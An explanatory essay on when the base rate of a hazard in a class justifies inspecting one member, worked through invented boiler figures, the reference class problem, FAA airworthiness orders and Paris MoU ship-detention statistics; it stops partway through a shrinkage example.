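# Base rates for a class of objects as grounds for inspecting one of them

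## What is it to inspect one object because of its class?

Inspectors often examine an aircraft, a ship, a house or a company although nobody has found anything wrong with it. Their reason is a statistic about other things of the same kind, such as how often planes of one design have cracked or restaurants in one chain have failed hygiene checks. Safety regulators routinely use the frequency of a problem in a group to justify inspecting one member. The same reasoning comes up for companies that train AI models, where an inspection is usually called an audit. Whether the reasoning is sound depends on several separate questions, which are easiest to see in a small case.

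Suppose that a manufacturer has sold 1,000 gas boilers of one model. The factory fitted twenty of them with valves from a bad batch, those twenty valves leak, and nobody recorded which boilers got them. One of the 1,000 boilers heats a particular house, whose owner has noticed nothing unusual. (The boilers are an invention, and so are all the figures about them below.)

The hazard is the fault, danger or violation that an inspection looks for, in this case the leaking valve. A class is a set of objects with a feature in common, such as their age, owner or location. The 1,000 boilers form a class because they share a design. The base rate is the share of the class that has the hazard, which here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. An inspection is an examination that yields evidence about one object, as when a fitter holds a gas detector to the valve in this house. Recounting the bad valves in the factory's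 records is not an inspection, because it yields evidence about the class as a whole.

If 2% of the boilers in a class leak, one can infer that the boiler in a particular house has a 2% probability of leaking. Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for moving from the frequency of a property in a class to its probability for one member. This inference works only for someone who knows nothing else relevant. For an owner who smells gas in the kitchen, the right probability is much higher than 2%.

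### Three conclusions from one number

People might use the 2% to support quite different conclusions. It doesn't support the conclusion that this boiler leaks, because the valve has a 98% chance of being sound.

Another conclusion is that the owner should pay a penalty for running a dangerous appliance. This conclusion is even weaker. It assumes that the boiler leaks, and if the authorities fined every owner because of the statistic, they would fine 980 people with sound valves along with the 20 whose valves are faulty. A high enough base rate would support the claim that the boiler leaks, but it might never justify the penalty, because many lawyers and philosophers hold that a frequency alone, however high, is not enough for a verdict against one person.

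The last conclusion is that someone should look at the valve, and here 2% may be enough. A person can recommend a check without claiming that the boiler leaks, so finding a sound valve does not prove the advice wrong. The advice depends on how the chance of finding a leak compares with the trouble of looking. 2% seems a good reason to call a fitter if the check takes a few minutes and a leak can kill, but it might not be if the fitter had to knock down a wall to reach the valve.

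### What an alarm or a clean result adds

The 2% is a prior probability: the probability that this boiler leaks before the fitter has taken a reading. The probability after the reading is the posterior. How far the reading moves the one towards the other depends on how well the inspection works, and two numbers describe that. Sensitivity is the probability that the inspection finds the hazard when it is there. Let it be 90%. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the inspection reports the hazard when it is absent. Let that be 5%. If the fitter visited all 1,000 houses, the results on average would look like this:

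| | Leaking valve | Sound valve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 boilers that set off the detector, 18 leak, which is about 27%. Of the 933 that do not, 2 leak, which is about 0.2%. So an alarm in this house raises the probability of a leak from 2% to 27%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.2%. Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer without the counting. It divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm, true or false (the vertical bar means "given"):

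P(leak | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the reading, the odds of a leak are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm is 18 times as likely from a leaking valve as from a sound one (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18, making them 18 to 49. A second alarm, from a detector whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies the odds by 18 again and brings the probability to about 87%. But if paint fumes in the cupboard set off the first detector and would also set off the second, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of a leak.

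At 27%, a leak is still less likely than a sound valve. The fitter now has good reason to shut off the gas and take the valve apart, but still has no grounds for telling the owner that the boiler is faulty. More than half of this detector's alarms are correct only if the base rate exceeds 1 in 19, a little over 5%. *The Base Rate Fallacy*, by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, gives a similar case in which a drug test is 90% accurate and 10% of the people who take it use drugs. Among 100 people, 9 of the 10 users test positive, and so do 9 of the 90 non-users, so a positive result means a 50% chance of drug use.

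Many people would put the answer in both cases near 90%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) defines the fallacy as a tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the individual, instead of combining the two. On Bar-Hillel's account, people rely on the information that seems most relevant and ignore the rest. They would ignore the 2% because it seems to be about other people's boilers, whereas the alarm seems to be about this one. She tested the account with problems that varied how relevant the base rate looked, and her subjects did combine the two kinds of information when both seemed equally relevant. In inspections, someone who dismisses the 2% as a fact about other boilers will see no reason to visit the house, and someone who forgets it after the alarm will treat a 27% chance as close to proof.

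Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are also less stable than the table suggests, at least where a person has to spot the hazard by eye. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for a target that was present either in about half of the trials or in far fewer, most often 2 to 5%. When targets were rare, searchers became much readier to answer that nothing was there, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. (Psychologists also call this ability "sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from the 90% above.) In some experiments the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30 and 40% when only the frequency of the target changed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the example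 of a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose four-fold when targets were cut from 50% of trials to 1%.

The size of the shift outside the laboratory remains uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found the biggest shifts in the smallest studies, a possible sign of publication bias. They also found that the effect is stronger with immediate feedback after every answer, which few working inspectors get. Still, the direction of the shift is a problem for anyone who inspects a class with a low base rate. Suppose that after hundreds of sound valves the fitter's sensitivity falls to 65% and the false-alarm rate to 2% (these figures are also invented). An alarm would then mean a 40% chance of a leak, which is higher than before. But a clean result, which nearly every household gets, would leave a 0.7% chance, over three times the earlier figure.

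### Four kinds of inspection

The fitter might come to the house for reasons other than the 2%. A targeted inspection checks an object whose estimated risk is higher than that of others, as when the fitter comes because this model leaks more often than most. A random inspection checks an object picked by lot. A routine inspection follows a schedule that covers everything of a kind, such as every boiler every second year. A for-cause inspection responds to evidence about the particular object, such as the owner's complaint of a smell.

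Regulators make much the same distinctions. In *Inspections to Protect the Food Supply*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes routine visits from targeted ones, which are based on specific food-safety risks, and from for-cause visits, which follow an outbreak, a consumer complaint or a recall. For makers of medical products, the FDA ties for-cause inspection to a "reason to believe that a facility has quality problems". The North Carolina Department of Labor calls such visits "unprogrammed" and reserves the term for those prompted by alleged hazards at a specific employer and worksite.

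In practice the kinds of inspection overlap. A routine schedule can depend on class. For example, US law requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least every three years and others at least every five. The FDA also targets facilities based on their own compliance history, which is evidence about the individual facility and not only about its class.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) selects workplaces for inspection both by their injury rates and at random. *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) directs its inspectors to workplaces whose employers report high or rising rates of injuries serious enough to keep people off work or move them to other duties. A high injury rate is more informative about a workplace than a model number is about a boiler, but it is not by itself evidence of any particular violation. OSHA adds a random sample of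 workplaces that report low rates, to check that the reports are reliable, and a random sample of those that sent no report. Without these samples, employers could lower their chance of inspection by under-reporting or not reporting.

Visiting the house because of the 2% base rate is a pure form of targeted inspection. The owner has no record and has made no complaint, and the risk estimate is based entirely on other boilers.

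### The steps of the inference

To justify inspecting an object because of its class, someone has to pick the class, estimate its base rate, apply that rate to the object, compare the risk with the costs, satisfy the rules on who may be inspected, and check the results afterwards. The boiler example hides most of this work because the class and the rate are given. A recent order about airliners includes all the steps.

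Airlines had found cracks near a forward door on older Boeing 737s, the "Next Generation" models, in a reinforcing part called the bear strap. In 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed inspections of a newer model, the 737 MAX, on the grounds that the two have "a similar design and build process". Nobody had reported such a crack on a MAX. The agency made the order final in August 2026, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), for 471 aircraft on the US register. The case for inspection depended on putting the MAX in the same class as the older 737s, because the MAX's own record showed no such cracks.

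The order gives no percentage for the base rate, only the finding that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. Inspections for an earlier fault in the Next Generation planes, cracks in a part that helps hold the wings on, did produce a measured rate. HeraldNet's *Cracks were found in a key structural part on 38 Boeing jets* reports that airlines had inspected 810 planes by October 2019 and found 38 in need of repair, about 5%. That rate may not hold for the whole fleet, because the first 810 probably included a large share of heavily used aircraft. The FAA had set a seven-day deadline for planes with more than 30,000 flight cycles, as Airwise reported in *Cracks Found on 38 Boeing 737NG Aircraft* (2019).

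How well the rate for a class applies to a single plane also depends on wear. A new MAX has had little time to develop a fatigue crack, whatever the rate among old 737s. United Airlines told CBS News that even its oldest MAX would not reach the required inspection for some time (*FAA orders inspections of Boeing 737 Max jets after cracks found*). In its comments on the proposal, the Foundation for Aviation Safety asked why the checks should not come much earlier. The FAA replied that it had timed them to give several chances to detect a crack before it reaches a critical length. Repeated checks make up for imperfect sensitivity, because an inspector who misses a small crack may find it at the next check if the crack grows slowly enough.

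In this case, inspection cost little compared with the risk, which was the possible failure of a main structural part of the aircraft. The FAA estimated that the first visual check would take one hour's labour and cost $85 a plane, or $40,035 for the US fleet. Each later round of detailed inspection would cost up to $340 a plane. The FAA had no firm figures for repairs.

Even a cheap and sensible inspection requires authority. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and finds that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others "of the same type design". These rules let the agency reason from some members of a class to the rest. A fitter at the door of a private house cannot count on a similar rule, and the 2% base rate does not itself authorize an inspection.

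The last step is to check the results, which inspectors can neglect for years without anyone noticing. OSHA reviewed 652 inspections from its targeting programme between April 2023 and December 2024 and compared them with its other planned inspections outside construction. The targeted workplaces had more violations per inspection, but about the same number of serious ones. There is little to review yet for the 737 MAX. CBS News reported no cracks in any MAX at the time of the order, but most of the evidence will come only as the planes age. If cracks appear, the FAA was right to judge the newer planes by the older ones. A long run of clean inspections on heavily used MAX aircraft would suggest that the MAX should have been classed separately for this hazard.

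## Which class should the object be counted in?

The FAA's order on door cracks put the 737 MAX in the same class as the older 737s. But a MAX is also young, belongs to a particular airline and makes a certain number of flights a day, and the class of aircraft sharing each of these features may have a different rate of cracks. Similarly, the boiler in the house is one of 1,000 of its model, of which 2% leak, but it can also be classed with the boilers in its street, those of its age or those installed by the same fitter. A direct inference from each class could give a different probability that the boiler's valve leaks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where the reference class is the class whose frequency is used in the inference.

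The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, in *The Logic of Chance*. His example was a man called John Smith, whose chances of survival someone wants to know. Smith is an Englishman, but he also comes from one part of England and lives in a particular place, and the list of such facts is endless. Many of them are relevant to how long he will live. Venn thought that people leave them out for a practical rather than a theoretical reason. Each added fact shrinks the class, until it has too few people to give a reliable average.

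### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

In 1949, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the rule that an object should be counted in the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates it with a neighbour's dog, Flint. Suppose that 5% of dogs have fleas. Flint is a dachshund, so anyone who knows the rate among dachshunds should use that rate for him instead of the 5%. One class is narrower than another only if all its members also belong to the other. Brown dogs are not a narrower class than dachshunds, even if there are fewer of them, because some brown dogs are not dachshunds.

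The word "reliable" matters as much as "narrowest". The narrowest class that Flint belongs to contains only Flint, so its flea rate is either 0% or 100%. Nobody can know which without examining the dog, and the examination leaves nothing to infer from the rate.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) recount a case in which someone used too wide a class. A woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington took the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, for an attendant and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so the share of attendants among black men dressed as he was, out of uniform, was zero. She could have seen from his clothes that he belonged in that narrower class.

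Most people find it obvious that a narrower class is better, and few philosophers have argued for it. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn argues for it by asking which policy makes the most accurate predictions. In an invented example, a search of the factory's records places 12 of the 20 bad valves among the 200 boilers from March and 8 among the other 800. The rate is then 6% for March boilers and 1% for the rest. If we score each prediction by the square of its distance from the truth (1 for a leaking valve, 0 for a sound one), predicting 2% for every boiler gives a total error of 19.6, while predicting 6% for the March boilers and 1% for the others gives 19.2.

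Thorn proves that this holds generally. Among policies that give the same probability to objects one cannot tell apart, none scores better than using the rate in the narrowest class one can distinguish. The result holds for all "proper" scoring rules, under which people expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Squared error is a proper rule, but plain distance from the truth is not. Using distance here would have the absurd result that the best policy is to predict 0% for every boiler, since nearly all of them are sound.

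The small difference between 19.6 and 19.2 matters to a fitter with time for 200 visits. The March boilers contain 12 leaks, whereas 200 boilers chosen at random from the whole class would contain about 4.

Some predictions may matter more than others, such as those about houses where children sleep. Thorn replies that if the fitter can identify those houses, they form a narrower class, and the same result applies within it. A more serious limit is that the proof assumes exact rates for the narrow classes. It also concerns total accuracy over a class, so it supports using 6% as a policy for March boilers but doesn't show that this one valve has a 6% chance of leaking in some deeper sense.

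### When the narrower rate is vague

Exact rates for narrow classes are rare. One example in the literature is about Roland, an Austrian man aged 32. Suppose that 27.3% of Austrian men smoke and that 35.7% of Austrian men aged 32 do. Reichenbach's rule then gives Roland a 35.7% probability of smoking. But a survey will usually reach far fewer 32-year-olds than men of all ages, so suppose instead that the rate for 32-year-olds is known only to be between 20% and 50%. That range is more relevant to Roland than the figure for all men, but less precise, and Reichenbach's rule gives no way to weigh relevance against precision.

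The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed using the wide class's precise rate whenever it falls inside the narrow class's vaguer range, which gives Roland a probability of 27.3%. But under this rule a one-point change in the data can change the answer too much, especially for an inspector who is ranking houses by risk. Suppose the narrow class's range is 20% to 60%. If the wide class's rate is 20%, the answer is exactly 20%, but if it is 19%, it falls outside the range and the answer becomes the whole range.

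Thorn would use the wide class to estimate the rate in the narrow one. He treats the narrow class as one of the many groups of its size that someone could draw from the wide class, most of which have a rate close to that of the whole. This method can pull the estimate too far towards the wide class's rate. Suppose that 25 of 100 boilers leak, and that a particular ten include either two leaking boilers or seven (invented figures again). Groups of ten with two leaks are about 156 times as common as groups with seven, so the method puts the rate among the ten at 20.3%, close to the 20% it would give if seven were impossible. That is fair if someone drew the ten by lot. But if the fitter singled them out because they hang in damp cellars and he suspected that damp causes leaks, treating them as a random draw means assuming that his suspicion is baseless. The question of how far to pull a small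 class's rate towards that of a larger one is partly statistical, and the next section discusses it.

### Classes that overlap

Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when neither class lies inside the other. In Thorn's example, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live for at least twelve years. Flint is both, and nobody has figures for dogs that are both. Reichenbach's advice was to make no judgement. Thorn finds this too cautious and thinks it reasonable to put the probability that Flint lives that long between 40% and 60%. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that one can often do better by direct inference from a class more specific than either of the two.

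A figure between the two classes' rates is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about what causes the property, but some knowledge of the causes can show that the guess is bad. Suppose 2% of boilers of one model leak, as do 6% of all boilers in a hard-water district (both figures are invented). If limescale attacks the type of valve this model uses, boilers of this model in the district may leak at a rate far above 6%.

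Roth and Tolbert discuss a harder case, from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if one counts him among all the spectators, 10% among the scouts and 33% among the Canadians.

The totals show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who was both. If eleven people had paid, the totals would not settle whether he was one of them. It is therefore worth checking what several rates imply together before choosing between them.

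The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects other accounts of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies. People who regard probability as a physical tendency still have to decide which features of the situation produce the tendency. Those who regard it as the degree to which evidence supports a claim have to decide which evidence to include. Those who regard it as personal confidence can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent set of opinions, but then probability doesn't help anyone decide whether to inspect. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to a condition. On his view, the boiler has one probability of leaking given its model and another given its district, but none apart from any such condition. Thorn is less pessimistic, because he thinks Hájek's doubts about direct inference depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's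 version of it.

### Many predictions at once

Insurers, hospitals and inspectors usually use a statistical model to score thousands of cases. Machine learning does not remove the arbitrary choice of class, since equally accurate neural networks often give the same individual different scores. But Roth and Tolbert argue that scoring many cases makes the problem easier.

Roth and Tolbert give the example of a hospital that predicts each patient's chance of readmission within twelve weeks. Two models may both match the hospital's records for every group that anyone has checked, such as the over-70s or people with diabetes, and still give many patients quite different chances. The records may not show which model is right about a single patient. But the patients on whom the models disagree are themselves a class, and the hospital can check how many of them were readmitted. Suppose that for 1,000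 such patients one model predicts 30% on average and the other 10%, and that 240 are readmitted (invented figures). The observed 24% refutes the second model for this class and shows that the first is six points too high. The hospital can correct both and then look for another class on which they disagree. Roth and Tolbert conclude that nobody has to be left with two equally well-supported models that differ substantially about a substantial share of the population.

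Two corrected models can still disagree about one patient, and whether that patient returns does not reveal whether the chance was 10% or 30%. The method also needs outcomes, which are harder for inspectors to get. A hospital can easily find out who comes back, but a cracked part may stay hidden until someone looks, so an agency with two conflicting models would have to inspect some of the objects on which the models disagree. The method also needs a large number of cases, and many classes that worry inspectors contain only a hundred objects or so.

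### A class drawn by shared cause

The FAA faced a class of about that size in November 2025. On 4 November a UPS cargo plane, an MD-11, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, along with the pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing. The crash killed the three crew and twelve people on the ground, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. On 8 November the FAA banned every MD-11 from flying until it had passed an inspection. The ban covered 109 aircraft on the US register. On 14 November the FAA added the DC-10 and the MD-10, whose engine-pylon structure was "similar in design", bringing the total to 167.

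The FAA had almost no frequency data. It cited one accident, which is very little evidence of the rate in a fleet of about a hundred, and it cited none for the DC-10 and MD-10. It also did not know the cause, which was still under investigation according to both orders. It conjectured that if something in the pylon's design had allowed the engine to detach, other aircraft with that design were in the same danger.

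Inspections soon supported the conjecture, at least for the MD-11. At one of the two points where the pylon joins the wing, a bolt runs through a steel ball bearing that sits inside two metal lugs. The ball is surrounded by a collar called the race. UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s and found fractured races on three, about 12%, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). Flying's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* mentions cracks at several operators but gives no numbers.

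Lee (2026) reported in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* that all three UPS aircraft had CF6 engines, and so did the plane that crashed. This suggests a narrower class, MD-11s with CF6 engines, but the three cases alone are not enough to calculate its rate. If only three of the 26 aircraft had that engine, then every aircraft with it had a fractured race, but if all 26 did, the shared engine type is not evidence of a higher rate.

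According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks in the crashed plane's race had started at a groove on its inner surface, around the entire circumference. Aviation Week describes evidence from a May 2026 hearing that showed how this could bring down an aircraft. A fractured race changes how the load falls on the lugs, which can then crack. Boeing had calculated that if one lug failed the other would hold, but both broke. The NTSB has not yet formally ruled on the probable cause, and Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reported in July that the final report might not appear until early 2027.

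Once the mechanism is clear, the class to worry about is aircraft with a grooved race, rather than all MD-11s. Boeing had already designed a bearing without the groove. Its 2011 letter to airlines recommended replacing worn bearings with the new type, but airlines could still fit the old one, so an inspector could not tell from an aircraft's model which bearing it had. In May 2026 the FAA ended the grounding by approving a Boeing plan to replace the bearing and inspect the engine mounts more often, and FedEx began flying its MD-11s again, according to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall’s deadly UPS* (2026). UPS had already retired its own. The fractures at UPS are not evidence about the DC-10 or the MD-10, which the FAA had included in the grounding only because of their similar design.

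The count of earlier failures had given little warning before the crash. The NTSB's investigation found that the bearing had failed ten times before. Boeing knew of seven failures and the FAA of four, and only two were known to both. FAA officials testified that four reports over several years would not have been enough to show a trend, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*. They may be right, but a single case from 2007, in which mechanics found a fractured race and a cracked lug on the same aircraft, could have shown how an engine might come loose. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, testified that the information about the cracked lug never entered the process Boeing and the FAA use to assess such events. She thought it might well have changed the decision.

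### Choosing a class to get the wanted rate

A shared cause is a good reason to put objects in one class. Almost any two things resemble each other in some way, so anyone who groups objects by a shared feature, such as a bearing, an owner or the computing power behind an AI model, has to ask how that feature could contribute to the hazard. Otherwise, they could pick whichever class gives the rate they want.

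Suppose a fitter wants to get into a particular house to inspect its boiler. He can put that boiler in a class with 19 that his colleagues have already found leaking, and the rate for the class is at least 95%. An owner who wants to keep him out can put the same boiler in a class with 400 that have passed inspection, and the rate is at most 1 in 401. (The numbers are invented.) Both classes are narrower than the class of all 1,000 boilers, and both have excellent statistics, so Reichenbach's rule as it stands would allow either. Kyburg noticed this problem in 1961. Thorn gives the example of a class containing Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. Philosophers have usually answered that a class must rest on a "projectable" property, roughly one whose pattern in past cases is a reason to expect the same in new ones. Thorn complains that they left this notion unexplained,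 and he proposes criteria for when a statistic is relevant. A simple rule against defining a class by whether its members have the hazard excludes the crude cases.

More plausible abuses use ordinary classes. A boiler can be classed by its model, age, installer, street and perhaps landlord. A fitter who looks up all the rates and cites only the highest will often find one that seems to justify a visit, partly because small classes can have extreme rates by chance. The owner can do the same with the lowest rate, and both rates may be correct.

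The remedy is to choose the class and justify the choice before looking at the rates, and then to treat all its members alike. Thorn's accuracy argument already includes equal treatment, because it covers only policies that give the same probability to objects their user cannot tell apart. A fitter who cites the 6% for March boilers to get into one house has to accept that the case for visiting the other 199 is just as strong. He also cannot cite the overall 2% for a boiler he knows is from April, because the rate outside March is 1%. The FAA's first order treated the class evenly by grounding FedEx's MD-11s as well as UPS's, although a UPS accident prompted it.

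## How well must the class's rate be known?

Inspectors usually have to estimate a class's base rate from a limited number of past inspections. Port authorities do this for ships and publish their counts, so anyone can check how reliable the estimates are.

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which must ensure that the ship meets international safety rules. Some flag states neglect this duty, so ports also inspect visiting foreign ships. If inspectors find faults that make a ship unseaworthy, they detain it, meaning it may not sail. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which now has 27 members (Paris MoU, 2026). The members rate each flag state by how often inspectors detain its ships. The class is therefore the ships under one flag, and the hazard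 is a condition bad enough for detention.

The rate depends heavily on which hazard is chosen, so anyone who quotes a rate has to say which hazard it measures. The Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, *Port State Control*, records 16,474 inspections. Inspectors found at least one deficiency in 60% of them, but only 688, or 4.18%, led to a detention. For ships under Tanzania's flag, inspectors found a deficiency in all 85 inspections, and 24 led to a detention.

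### How a flag gets on the blacklist

The Paris MoU sorts flags into a white, a grey and a black list, using the last three years of results. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in that time to appear on any of them. It goes on the blacklist if its detentions exceed this limit, where N is the number of inspections:

limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

The first term is the expected number of detentions at a rate of 7%. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* calls the 7% a yardstick, and the organisation's committee chose it as a matter of policy. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the count from the expected number. A margin of 1.645 standard deviations gives a flag with a true rate of 7% about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. The 0.5 corrects for detentions coming in whole numbers.

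Ships from Saint Kitts and Nevis had 372 inspections between 2023 and 2025. At a detention rate of 7%, the expected number of detentions is 26.0, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The blacklist limit is therefore 26.0 + 0.5 + 8.1, or about 35. Inspectors made 42 detentions, so the flag is on the blacklist.

The Paris MoU measures how far a flag is over the limit with an "excess factor", which it calculates by raising the yardstick in steps of three percentage points. Raising the yardstick from 7% to 10% would give Saint Kitts and Nevis a limit of about 47. Its 42 detentions lie 59% of the way from its limit at 7% to its limit at 10%, so its excess factor is 1.59. A factor between 1 and 2 counts as medium risk, and a factor of 4 or more as very high risk. Tanzania, with 59 detentions in 205 inspections, has a factor of 6.55 and would exceed the limit even with a yardstick of 22%.

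A flag goes on the white list if its detentions fall below a second limit, calculated by subtracting the two margins from 0.07N instead of adding them. Flags between the limits go on the grey list. The table shows some results for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Blacklist limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 433 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 22 | Grey |
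| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | 5 | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 35 | Black |
| Viet Nam | 44 | 9 | 20.5% | 6 | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | 21 | Black |

A flag is grey when the evidence doesn't show clearly whether its detention rate is above or below 7%, so a grey flag can have a lower rate than a white one or a higher rate than a black one. South Korea is grey but has a lower rate than Panama, which is on the white list. Panama's rate is above the average of about 4%, but thousands of inspections show that it is below 7%. Tunisia, which would have been blacklisted with one more detention, has a higher rate than Saint Kitts and Nevis, which is on the blacklist.

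How precisely one needs to know a rate depends on the decision. With only 44 inspections, Viet Nam's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. That range is narrow enough to tell whether the rate exceeds 7%, but too wide to decide whether to inspect Vietnamese ships ahead of Togo's, which have a rate of 13%.

The Paris MoU will replace this method in July 2027. Its *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the new method for the organisations that survey ships on behalf of flag states, which the Paris MoU promises to keep consistent with the method for flags. The new method compares each organisation's detention rate with the overall average. A rate below the average counts as high performance, and a rate at least twice the average counts as low. There will be no minimum number of inspections, but special criteria will prevent a single detention from putting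 an organisation with few inspections on the low list. If the Paris MoU applies the same method to flags, Panama will lose its place in the top group unless its rate improves.

### From the flag to the ship

A flag's rating is only one part of a ship's risk profile, which determines how often inspectors visit. Paris MoU's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019) assigns points as follows:

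| Feature of the ship | Points |
|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the blacklist | 1 if medium risk, 2 if worse |
| Certificates from an organisation with a low or very low rating | 1 |
| Company with a low or very low rating | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high-risk and is due for inspection six months after its last one. The interval is 12 months for a standard-risk ship and 36 months for a low-risk ship. To qualify as low-risk, a ship must pass a list of tests, including having a white-listed flag and no detentions in the past three years. Inspectors may come somewhat before an inspection is due. They must also carry out an unscheduled, for-cause inspection after certain events, such as a collision on the way to port.

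A fifteen-year-old bulk carrier under Tanzania's flag gets two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, so it is high-risk even if its own record is clean. A ship's own detentions can add only one point. Most of the profile consists of direct inferences from several overlapping classes, combined using points.

The points measure more than the chance of a detention. In 2025, inspectors detained oil tankers in 2.7% of inspections and gas carriers in 1.4%, but general cargo ships in 6.8%. Tankers and gas carriers nevertheless get two points for their type, while general cargo ships get none. This makes sense if the points also reflect how much damage an accident could do. Council of the European Union (2024) sets out a revised table for EU ports that reduces the points for type to one and adds points for deficiencies found on the ship. Under that table, the bulk carrier above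 would score four and would no longer be high-risk on its class alone.

The profile also double counts age to some extent. The formula for the blacklist uses only the numbers of inspections and detentions, so a flag with many old ships may do badly because they are old, and the profile then adds a separate point for age. The flag's points would better measure what the flag itself contributes if the Paris MoU first compared ships of the same age and type. Perepelkin, Knapp and colleagues (2010), in *An improved methodology to measure flag performance for the shipping industry*, proposed a method they considered less biased and tried it on 207,821 observations.

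Even for ships under Tanzania's flag, about 71% of inspections end without a detention, so the flag is a reason to inspect a ship sooner but not to detain it.

### Few inspections, or no detentions

Small classes often have extreme rates by chance. Inspectors detained livestock carriers in 15.1% of inspections in 2024 and 4.3% in 2025. These ships may have improved, but the 2025 figure comes from only three detentions in 70 inspections, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. The 2025 rate for combination carriers, which can carry either oil or dry bulk cargo, was 25%, from one detention in four inspections.

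A class with no recorded cases presents a similar problem. Inspectors carried out 26 inspections of Kuwaiti ships between 2023 and 2025 and detained none, but Kuwait's true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is r, and the inspections are independent, the probability of no detentions in n inspections is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. This rate is close to 3/n when n is not very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

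Kuwait had no detentions in 26 inspections, so the upper bound on its detention rate is 3/26, or about 12%, which is roughly the observed rate for blacklisted Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Cayman Islands also had no detentions, but in 299 inspections, so their upper bound is about 1%. Only the Cayman Islands' record is strong evidence of a safe fleet. The Paris MoU leaves Kuwait off its lists because it has fewer than 30 inspections, so Kuwaiti ships cannot qualify as low-risk.

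Canada is on the white list with no detentions in 35 inspections. The upper bound on its detention rate is about 9%, and a flag with a true rate of 7% would have such a clean record about 8% of the time. The formula alone would require at least 50 clean inspections to put a flag below the white limit, so the Paris MoU seems to give small fleets with no detentions the benefit of the doubt. The European Union's *Directive 2009/16/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) called on member states to review the method, partly out of concern for fairness to small fleets.

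The rule of three applies only to objects that someone has inspected for the hazard. The lack of reported door cracks on the 471 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in the FAA's order would support an upper bound of 3 in 471 only if airlines had checked all of them for such cracks. Even then, the bound would apply only to aircraft of their present age.

### Pulling a small class towards the general rate

The previous section left open how far to pull a small class's rate towards that of a larger one, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. If a flag has few inspections and a very high rate, that rate is probably due partly to bad ships and partly to bad luck, so the best estimate lies between the flag's own rate and the general one.

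One way to do this is to start with a prior distribution, which describes what one would believe about a flag's rate before seeing its results. Suppose, as an illustration, that the prior is a Beta(2, 48) distribution. One can think of this as adding 50 imaginary inspections, of which 2 ended in detention. Its average is 4%, about the rate for all ships. The new estimate for Viet Nam is:

(9 + 2) ÷ (44 + 50) = 11 ÷ 94 ≈ 12%

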